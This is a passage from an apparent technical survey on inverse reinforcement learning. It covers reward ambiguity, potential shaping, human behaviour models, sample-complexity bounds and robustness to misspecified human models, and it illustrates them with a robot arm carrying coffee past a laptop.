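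This works because the shaping terms cancel along a path. Each step adds γΦ(s′), and the next step subtracts Φ(s′), which discounting multiplies by γ. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every path that starts in s₀.

Cao and colleagues counted how much freedom this leaves when the reward depends on the state and action. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. They showed that these n numbers are the value function. For any value function the robot picks, exactly one reward function produces both that value function and the observed policy. The person's actions reflect both the reward they get now and the reward they expect later, and watching them in one environment does not separate the two. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026),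 in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to continuous states and actions like those of a robot arm.

Skalse and Abate identify a further ambiguity when the reward also depends on the next state. *S′-redistribution*, as they call it, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If carrying the cup spills it 20% of the time, and the person's reward is −10 for a spill and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is −2. A reward function that gives 0 for a spill and −2.5 for a safe arrival has the same expected reward, so it fits the person's behaviour equally well. The robot can assume any reward for outcomes that never happen.

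### What each human model leaves open

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which reward functions remain possible under the three most common models of human behaviour: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and *maximum causal entropy*. In the last of these, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational person, they allow for their own later mistakes, so they might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections to miss.

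| Human model | Changes to the reward that never show in behaviour | What the robot can still learn about the training environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimality | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Which policies are best |

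The results in the table assume that the noise settings are known and that an optimal person demonstrates every action that ties for best. If the person demonstrates only one of the tied actions, the robot cannot recover even the full set of best policies.

A person who makes mistakes reveals more about what they want than one who doesn't. An optimal person always moves the cup away from the laptop, whether the reward for doing so is higher by 0.9 or by 900. If the difference is 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β of 2 moves it away 86% of the time, and the robot can calculate the difference from that rate. But the calculation is reliable only to the extent that the person's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula.

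None of this ambiguity matters for a robot that stays in the training environment and copies the best policy. Under the two noisy models, every reward function that fits the observed behavior ranks all policies in the same order. Under optimality, the reward functions that fit are only sure to agree on which policies are best, which is a problem if the robot is too weak or too slow to carry out the best policy and has to choose a second-best one.

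### Why a good fit can mislead in a new environment

The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. In the spilled coffee example, if the robot has a shakier gripper that spills 60% of the time, carrying the cup has an expected reward of −6 under the person's own reward function. Under the alternative, which fitted just as well before the change, the expected reward is −1, so a robot planning with that function would treat the shakier gripper as an improvement.

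A change in the discount factor can do as much damage. Suppose the robot plans in the two-state example with γ = 0.95 instead of the person's 0.9. With the original reward, it still moves the cup away from the laptop. With the shaped reward, it gets −1 at every step for keeping the cup far away, a discounted total that is now −20, but only a single −19 for moving it back. The robot therefore moves the cup back to the laptop and leaves it there. With this discount factor, the shaped reward ranks all policies in exactly the reverse of their order under the original reward.

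Even a tiny change is enough, because the person's behaviour doesn't limit the size of the potential. Raising Φ from 20 to 100 produces the same reversal at γ = 0.91. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds generally. Their measure of distance between reward functions runs from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. After any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, reward functions that fitted the old behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the person's actions never affect what happens next.

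These worst cases rely on very large rewards. If the robot knew that the reward for every step lay between −10 and 10, the two potentials in the example could differ by only about 11, and the ranking would not reverse until γ reached about 0.99. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) also proves that a reward function learned from one expert transfers when the transition probabilities change slightly. So Skalse and Abate's theorem does not imply that a robot will go wrong whenever someone moves a chair, but it does mean that a perfect fit to past behaviour provides no protection against such errors unless the robot also has some reason to exclude the strange reward functions.

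### Watching the person in more than one environment

One such reason is that the strange functions make wrong predictions elsewhere. In the three-path example, watching a person who never errs take one slight detour left w between 0.83 and 2.25. When the box blocks that path, going round is better only if w is above 1.2, so either choice lets the robot discard part of the range.

Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can estimate a person's reward for every state on a scale from worst to best. They assume that the person acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the person then chooses between staying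 there and a lottery that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent gives the state's reward. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, about 27 environments would be enough.

In a real kitchen, an experimenter can't make chance decide where the coffee ends up. A more realistic version of the problem limits the experimenter to a fixed set of environments, such as mazes with different walls. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With any single maze, the best estimate of these values was still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

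If the person is noisy in a known way, two environments are often enough. Cao and colleagues prove this for maximum-causal-entropy behaviour and rewards that depend on the state and action. Each environment leaves a value function free, but a reward function that explains both has to fit both sets of behaviour. The leftover freedom consists of pairs of functions w and w̃ that satisfy

w(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w̃(s′) for every state s and action a,

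where T₁ and T₂ are the transition probabilities, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, and the sums run over the next states s′. If at least one function in every such pair is constant, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run before anyone gives a demonstration. They arrange the equations in a matrix and calculate its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is twice the number of states, minus one. In the two-state example, watching the person at γ = 0.9 and again at γ = 0.95 gives the required rank of 3. The second observation would rule out the shaped reward, which predicts that the cup goes back to the laptop.

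However, nobody can set a person's discount factor, so in practice the robot would have to compare people who want the same thing but differ in patience, and have a measure of each person's patience. Changing the dynamics is easier, but the person's wishes must stay the same when the environment changes. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the inferred reward.

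A known deadline can take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour at different times before the deadline can identify a reward that stays the same from step to step. With one step left in the two-state example, someone with the original reward has no reason to move the cup, because the reward for a step depends only on where the cup is when the step starts. Someone with the shaped reward would still move it away to gain 18. For this to work, the robot must know what reward the person gets when time runs out. The person must also be able to reach every state, and their actions must have sufficiently varied effects.

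Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments a person is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if part of the state changes independently of the person's actions. Suppose a coworker enters and leaves the room regardless of what the robot arm is doing. The person controlling the arm may be happier when the coworker is there, but their behaviour can't show this because none of their actions affects it. The missing preference matters only if the robot is later given a way to influence whether the coworker stays.

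Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) note in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single environment leaves the reward unidentifiable, even when a person and a robot act together and the person tries to resolve the robot's uncertainty. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few listed features does help, as Rolland and colleagues show, because most shaped rewards cannot be written that way.

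The latest paper, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), studies which environments to use. The learner first tries each available environment in turn, then requests demonstrations wherever it expects to learn most. Villin and colleagues prove that part of the resulting loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, and it never shrinks. In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version that chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through them did after 100. The first version often picked mazes with unreachable goals, because an expert who wandered evenly there showed that the other squares were all worth the same. The main proofs assume an expert who follows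 the maximum-entropy model with a known noise level, and a reward that is linear in known features.

### When the robot doesn't know how the person plans

All these results take the human model as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They represent a person's behaviour as p(R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner* that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot knows the behaviour perfectly and has to work out what comes from p and what comes from R.

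Any reward function R that the robot proposes can fit the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores R and outputs that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate explanations and a fourth that reverses the true one. The table applies all four to the person who steers the coffee around the laptop.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
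|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | They want nothing and avoid the laptop by reflex |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They want every movement exactly as they made it, wobbles included |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They hate every movement they make |
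| Reversed | The true planner, applied to the negative of the reward it receives | The negative of the true reward | They want coffee on the laptop and are very bad at getting it there |

In the reversed explanation, the two minus signs cancel and leave p(R), the behaviour the robot saw. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help the robot choose between the explanations, because each can account for everything the person would do in every environment.

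A robot that accepts all these possibilities has no policy that guarantees low regret. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose a reward function R and its negative both fit the behaviour. If the best policy scores 10 under R, the worst scores 0 and the robot's scores 7, the robot's regret is 3. Under −R the worst policy becomes the best, and the robot's regret is 7. A policy that scores 5 under R has a regret of 5 in both cases, and no policy can keep both regrets below 5. The bound describes the worst case, and it matters only for a robot with no grounds for thinking R more likely than −R.

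### Why simplicity does not help

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since wanting coffee on a laptop and reliably failing seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any planner and reward that fit will produce the policy once a short instruction applies one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
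2. Short instructions can also build each of the three degenerate explanations from the policy. They are therefore hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them among the simplest explanations available.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes only a few more symbols. The reversed explanation is therefore about as simple as the true one.

They also argue that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. The true explanation would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on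 it. If the true explanation were as simple as the others, the robot still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

A more serious weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol and every rival is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which the instructions in the three steps are short, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is an open problem. But a specially designed language would do little to help the robot infer what the person wants, because its designer would already need to know the true explanation and would be building it into the language.

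Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length barely penalises the indifferent explanation, which does little more than run the policy. Penalising only complex rewards favours the zero reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that others could be built by using the indifferent explanation in some states and the greedy one in the rest. The reversed explanation also passes this test whenever the true one does.

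### What would settle it

The theorem applies only when the robot assumes nothing about the planner. The methods for turning demonstrations into weights produce sensible answers because their users assume Boltzmann rationality with a positive β, which implies that people tend to choose what they want. This excludes all four explanations in the table for anyone who has preferences and sometimes errs. No amount of behaviour could confirm the assumption, because the reversed explanation makes exactly the same predictions.

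Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*, and they respond to the theorem by looking for a minimal set of them. People's judgements of what others want and where they have slipped up often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Some of these may be quite weak. To reject the reversed explanation, a robot need only assume that people serve their own wishes better than someone trying to defeat those wishes would. That fixes the direction of the reward but leaves open which deviations are mistakes, and therefore how far the person would go to protect the laptop. Another option is to learn the planner from tasks with assigned goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did for β, and assume that it carries over to people's own goals.

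Evidence about how the person reasons could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want Bob's money and think four tens unlikely given the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has four tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, but she calls in either case. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which reward she has. One version would estimate her chances from the cards and call when they are good, while the other would estimate them from Bob's manner and call when they are bad.

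Asking Alice would be easier, but her answer is another action, and the robot would have to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. Reading the code also requires assuming that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. A human brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would first have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

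## Proofs about few demonstrations and wrong human models

A robot that helps someone in a kitchen sees only a limited number of demonstrations, and its model of their behavior will be at least slightly wrong. Theorists have mostly studied these two problems separately, asking either how many demonstrations are enough when the other assumptions hold, or how much error a wrong human model causes in the inference when data are plentiful.

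### How many demonstrations a guarantee requires

Abbeel and Ng prove that their feature-matching algorithm performs nearly as well as the person after m demonstrations, provided that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

k is the number of features, ε is the most total reward the robot may lose compared with the person, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so two policies can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) in total reward. The robot may therefore lose at most a fraction ε(1 − γ) of the largest possible loss.

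With four features and 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

| Largest loss allowed | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16,241 |
| 10% | 4,061 |
| 20% | 1,016 |
| 50% | 163 |
| 100% | 41 |

The bound in the last row allows the worst possible loss, so the formula guarantees nothing with 40 demonstrations or fewer. People usually give a robot one to ten demonstrations.

The numbers are so large because they cover even the most erratic demonstrator. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray when each measurement could fall anywhere between two extremes. If the robot knew in advance that a person's feature totals always stayed within a band a tenth as wide, the requirement would fall by a factor of 100, from 4,061 to 41. Someone who repeated exactly the same path in a predictable environment would reveal their totals in a single demonstration.

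The proof's bound is also looser than it needs to be. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* removes the factor k from the requirement but adds a factor of 9, so it needs fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features. With four features, it needs about 9,100. Bounding the error in each feature separately, instead of the combined error, cuts Abbeel and Ng's 4,061 demonstrations to 1,016, which is still a hundred times more than most people would be willing to give.

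In practice the algorithm can do much better than its guarantee. For the 64 features in Abbeel and Ng's grid world, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% would require about 100,000 demonstrations. In their simulations, a few demonstrations from an optimal expert were enough to come close to the expert's performance. A robot with three demonstrations may therefore do well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

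### Why good performance is easier than the right reward

The formula covers only the robot's performance, and to perform well the robot has to match four feature totals. To recover the reward, it would have to work backwards from the totals to the weights, and many different weights can produce the same totals. In the three-path example, a robot that copies an errorless person's slight detour loses no performance after one demonstration, but even a million demonstrations would leave w anywhere between 0.83 and 2.25.

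The performance guarantee extends to incomplete lists of features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the person also cares about something the robot doesn't measure, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest effect of that concern on the reward of any state. The inferred weights can be further off, because the robot may attribute the missing concern to a listed feature that varies with it.

Abbeel and Ng's robot matches the expert's totals, so it also copies the expert's clumsiness. Syed and Schapire point out that it will do almost as well as the expert but not much better. Their own method treats learning as a game in which the robot picks a policy and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the person's. The weights must be consistent with what the robot already knows about whether more of each feature is better or worse, such as that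 more exposure is never better.

Suppose a person drags the arm along a wobbly path with length 1.9 and exposure 0.6. The slight detour, with length 1.5 and exposure 0.4, is better on both measures, so the robot can improve on the person without knowing w. Syed and Schapire's method works even without demonstrations, when it looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance. The improvement comes from prior knowledge, which is useful when data are scarce, but the robot doesn't learn from it how the person trades length against exposure.

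### Finding every compatible reward

A robot could try to find every reward function that fits the person's behavior, rather than choosing one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies this set, called the *feasible reward set*. If the person acts optimally, the set contains every reward function that makes their policy optimal, and if they are fallible, it contains every one under which their loss falls within a known range.

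Finding the whole set can take an enormous number of observations. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) let the robot choose any state and ask what the expert would do there. They also assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, which is enough to make ordinary reinforcement learning practical in very large environments. Even so, they prove that in the worst case the robot needs at least as many queries as there are states.

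Their proof needs only one feature and one step. In the coffee task, suppose there are 1,000 possible starting positions, and in each the person either keeps the cup level or tilts it. The feature is 1 for level and 0 for tilted, and its weight is between −1 and 1. If an optimal person keeps the cup level everywhere, the weight can be anything from 0 to 1. If they tilt it in just one position, they must be indifferent, so the weight is 0. A robot that has checked 999 positions and found the cup level in all of them still doesn't know which case it is in.

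Lazzati and colleagues prove the same lower bound for suboptimal experts, but it matters less there. Suppose the robot knows that the person loses at most 0.05 on average. The feasible weights run from −0.05 to 1 if the person keeps the cup level everywhere, and from −0.05005 to 1 if they tilt it in one position out of 1,000. The theorem still applies because it requires the robot to be able to reach any precision, but no user would answer 1,000 questions to move the lower limit by 0.00005. In this example, a single exception makes a real difference only if the allowed loss is below 0.001.

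Lazzati and colleagues respond by replacing the yes-or-no test with a score, which measures how much worse the expert's behaviour is than the best possible behaviour under a given reward function. If a person demonstrates the slight detour, w = 0.8 and w = 0 both fall outside the feasible set, but the slight detour is only 0.02 worse than the best path under w = 0.8 and 0.5 worse under w = 0. Their algorithm estimates the score of any proposed reward function and accepts the function if its score is low enough. The algorithm remains efficient in environments with very many states, but it accepts some reward functions that don't quite fit. It also cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only on options the person never takes.

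### Several imperfect demonstrators

Several people who all make mistakes can sometimes reveal more together than one expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a stated limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best. Each limit rules out some reward functions, and the robot keeps those that are consistent with every limit.

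Suppose one person takes the direct path, and the robot knows that this path is at most 0.3 worse than the best one, so w is at most 1.33. Another person takes the wide detour, which is at most 0.5 worse than the best path, so w is at least 1. Neither person took the slight detour, but it is the best path for every w between 1 and 1.33. This range is much narrower than the 0.83 to 2.25 that an errorless demonstration would leave.

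Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of possible reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time in situations that nobody has demonstrated and has a low enough declared limit. They also prove two bounds on how badly the ideal policy can score under any reward function left in the set. One bound is small when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to ideal behaviour. The other requires only that the demonstrators vary enough for somebody's limit to rule out each seriously wrong reward function, so it can apply even when no demonstrator is near-ideal.

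Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid world with 20 shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew one shortcut and gave 100 trajectories. Error was how far the ideal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward, so 0 would be perfect. Their method's error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method's error barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it pooled the trajectories and inferred high rewards for whatever most demonstrators did. When each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, error fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with Kim and colleagues' method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy.

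These results used up to 2,000 trajectories, far more than a household robot would get. The declared limits are an even bigger obstacle, because nobody can measure how far a person falls short without already knowing what they want. If w is really 2, the direct path is 0.7 worse than the best, so a declared limit of 0.3 makes the robot discard the true value. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when nobody knows them. Even correct limits are not enough to identify the person's reward function. A reward function that scores everything equally satisfies every limit, so the researchers choose the function that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a known poor policy.

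### Which errors in the human model are harmless

The robot's assumptions about how people choose are another source of error. Skalse and Abate call a human model robust to an error if a robot using the model still infers a good enough reward function from the person's real behaviour. "Good enough" can mean that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, that it ranks all policies in the same order. They assume unlimited data and let the reward function assign any number to any transition. The table lists the errors each standard model is robust to.

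| Model the robot assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on unpredictability, and some others with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

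A robot that assumes the person acts optimally interprets every slip as a deliberate choice, so any departure from the model can change which policies it considers best. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. If the robot needs only the best policy, the formula for the person's mistakes can be completely wrong, as long as the person still chooses the best action in each state more often than any other.

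A robot using the Boltzmann model can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling all the weights, which leaves the paths in the same order. If it fixes the weight on length at 1 to set the units, as in the three-path example, it can't do this, and a wrong β leads it to infer a wrong preference. Suppose the person has w = 1 and β = 2, but the robot assumes β = 1. With unlimited data, it infers w ≈ 0.76. Since this is below 0.83, the robot takes the direct path, which has a cost of 2.0 for the person instead of 1.9.

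### Small errors that reverse the reward

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, however small the error. The only exception for the discount factor is a task where the person's actions never affect what happens next. To measure the damage, Skalse and Abate again use their distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1. They call it STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", and compute it in three steps:

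1. Remove the parts of each reward function that never affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, keeping the smallest equivalent version.
2. Divide each reward function by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the results.

If the three paths are the only options, w = 0 and w = 1 are 0.27 apart, while w = 1 and w = 3 are 0.86 apart. The second pair is further apart because the wide detour is the best path under w = 3 but the worst under w = 1. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on regret. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function does little harm under the other, while a large one guarantees that some policy change that looks like an improvement under one does serious harm under the other.

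Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the robot assumes 0.95. Many reward functions explain the behaviour perfectly at 0.95. In their work on identifiability, Skalse and Abate proved that two of these can be almost 1 apart when measured at 0.9. The true reward function cannot be close to both, so at least one of them is about 0.5 or more away from it. The same argument applies if the robot assumes 0.901, or is slightly wrong about how often the cup spills.

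Small departures from the human model itself can also cause large errors. A person choosing between two paths, with β = 2 and a preference of 0.005 for the one further from the laptop, chooses that path 50.25% of the time. Someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour differs by half a percentage point, but their reward functions are a distance of 1 apart. Weakening both preferences brings their behaviour closer together but leaves the distance at 1. The same happens under any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, so any departure from such a model, however small, can cause a large error for some reward functions.

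How much this matters depends on why the behaviour looks random. Getting the person's preference backwards does little harm if they hardly care, but it could do a lot if they care a great deal and can barely control the arm. The robot can at least detect that the choices are close to even and ask the person.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a worst case but reach a more optimistic conclusion. They measure the error in the human model by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's real probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the actions the person actually takes. It is zero when the model matches the person's behaviour.

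Their negative theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the movements of an arm. For any set of demonstrations and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward function, but the squared error between that person's true weights and the ones the robot infers is more than half the largest possible.

The proof defines this person only after the data are known. Suppose the demonstrations show the cup passing exactly 31.42 centimetres from the laptop. The person doesn't care about the laptop but favours distances very close to 31.42. The favoured range is so narrow that their behaviour hardly differs from the model's overall, but the preference makes the observed data far more likely under their true weights than the robot's model implies. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.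 The person would also almost never pass at 31.4 or 31.5, which would require more precision than a human arm has.

The positive theorem rules out such people by requiring policies to be *strongly log-concave* in the weights. This means that a graph of an action's log-probability against the weights has a single peak and bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some constant c. If the model's divergence at the true weights is D, the theorem states that

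expected squared error in the weights ≤ 2D/c.

With unlimited data, the robot picks the weights that bring its model as close as possible to the person's behaviour, so moving from these to the true weights raises the divergence by at most D. Because the divergence curves upward at a rate of at least c, the same move raises it by at least cx²/2, where x is the distance between the two sets of weights. Therefore x² is at most 2D/c. This argument needs only the robot's model to be log-concave, which its designers can check. Hong and colleagues also require the person's behaviour to be log-concave, and their published proof averages one term over the wrong distribution, but the bound still holds.

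For the robot that assumed β = 1 for a person with β = 2, the divergence at the true weight w = 1 is 0.017. If w must lie between 0 and 3, c is about 0.099, so the error can be at most √(2 × 0.017 / 0.099), or about 0.58. The actual error was 0.24. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error by only about 30%.

The theorem does not cover the error from having few demonstrations. Hong and colleagues assume that the true weights are the ones a robot with a perfect human model would infer from the same data. The bound is therefore zero whenever the model is right, even after one demonstration. But if someone with w = 1 and β = 2 happens to demonstrate the slight detour once, a robot with exactly the right model would infer w = 1.60. That error of 0.60 is larger than the error from getting β wrong by a factor of two.

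Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. In Hong and colleagues' example of a three-by-three grid, moving up is the best first step when a certain weight is low or high, but not in between, so the graph has two peaks. This can happen when the human model scores single actions, because one step may begin routes to different places. It can't happen when the model scores whole paths and the reward is a weighted sum of features, although the graph may then bend only very slightly.

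For two common biases, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself. It is at most proportional to the person's error about the transition probabilities, or to the gap between the person's discount factor and the one the model assumes. The divergence therefore vanishes as the error or gap does, but the constants are huge. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, which is too large to show that a small gap is safe.

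### Tests with simulated and human pilots

Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary biases produce errors like their worst case or like their bound. They began with three 8-by-4 grid worlds in which a simulated person had to avoid lava and could go for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer one worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The robot knew everything except the value of the distant goal, which it estimated by choosing from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves went astray, which made them too keen on the distant goal. Others were short-sighted and settled too readily for the near one. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to the divergence.

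The second task was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position, with 32 candidates between 0 and 1. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished training. The researchers used 10,000 observations for each inference and repeated it with ten datasets. Small divergences again led to small errors.

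For the test with human data, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human. They then gave the robot human models ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation program itself, with mixtures in between. The robot located the pad more accurately the closer its model was to the imitation program.

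Sudden failures look less likely under natural biases in the experiments, but the test cases are easy. Each has only one unknown number, so the robot can't confuse one concern with another. The grid-world tests use exact probabilities instead of a sample. In the human test, the best model is a perfect copy of the behaviour it has to explain, and ten people's habits are averaged into one pilot. None of the tests covers a robot that has three demonstrations from one person and four weights to learn.

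### What this means for a robot with four features

The two analyses are compatible. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all reward functions, including strange ones that assign large rewards and penalties to individual transitions. Hong and colleagues consider a family of reward functions with a few adjustable numbers and average over the data. They also assume that one reward function fits the data best, whereas Skalse and Abate's results about the discount factor and the dynamics depend on several fitting equally well.

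Hong and colleagues measure error as the squared difference between weights. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still disagree about almost everything, as the people with opposite preferences of 0.005 do. Conversely, doubling every weight can produce a large squared difference without changing the person's preferences. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist. They avoided measuring performance because the robot may later work in an environment that magnifies tiny errors.

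A robot with four known features can't represent most of the strange reward functions in Skalse and Abate's proofs, so a slightly wrong discount factor need not make its inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose putting the cup down quickly earns a reward of 1 immediately, and putting it down carefully earns w after ten steps. If a person with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses each half the time, w must be 2.87. The robot's error in w grows with its error in the discount factor instead of jumping to the maximum. If it assumes 0.91, it infers 2.57, which is 10% too low, and if it assumes 0.95, it infers 1.67, which is 42% too low.

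But a short list of features also reduces some of the Boltzmann model's tolerance, which depends on the robot being able to fit the person's behaviour exactly. A robot that learns only a few weights often can't do this. Suppose someone with w = 1 takes the slight detour 48% of the time, the wide detour 47% and the direct path 5%, because their mistakes are nearly all on the cautious side. A robot with a separate reward for each path would correctly conclude that the slight detour is best. A robot that learns only w, with β = 2, infers w ≈ 2.4 and takes the wide detour. It attributes the person's caution in handling the arm to concern about the laptop, and more demonstrations would only make it more certain of the wrong w.

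This error is consistent with Hong and colleagues' theorem because the divergence in this case is large. But the robot can't calculate the divergence. It can work out c from its own model, but D compares that model with the person's behaviour at the true weights, which the robot is trying to find. Only an experimenter who already knows the true weights can measure D.

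## Experiments with simulated people

An experimenter can know a person's true reward weights by simulating the person with a program. The experimenter gives the program a reward function chosen in advance, called the *ground-truth reward*, and a planner with a built-in bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead. The program produces demonstrations, the robot infers a reward function from them, and the experimenter scores the inferred function against the ground-truth reward.

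*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives two reasons for using simulated people. Real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, so an experimenter can't isolate one bias in a volunteer. A volunteer's true reward function is also unknown. An experimenter could ask people what they want, but their answers may be biased too, and correcting them would require the kind of human model that the experiment is supposed to test.

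Simulations can show which errors in the human model reduce reward and by how much, but not whether real people have a particular bias or how strong it is.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues begin with the Bellman equation, which an optimal planner solves to find the value of each state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that could follow. Each simulated bias alters one part of the equation.

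| Part altered | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes picks a worse action |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Misjudges how much depends on chance |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Expects good or bad outcomes too often |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Weighs losses and gains differently |
| Sum of rewards | Duration neglect | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
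| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Discounts too steeply, or ignores everything beyond a few steps |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

The experiments tested these biases in 20 small random environments, with 64 candidate reward functions. The robot knew which bias the person had and exactly how strong it was. After 30 steps of behaviour, the robot identified the true reward function better from a biased person than from an optimal one for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion, and optimism helped most.

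This comparison uses each bias at its most helpful strength. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse. The experiment therefore shows that a known bias can help the robot, but it provides little evidence of how often it would.

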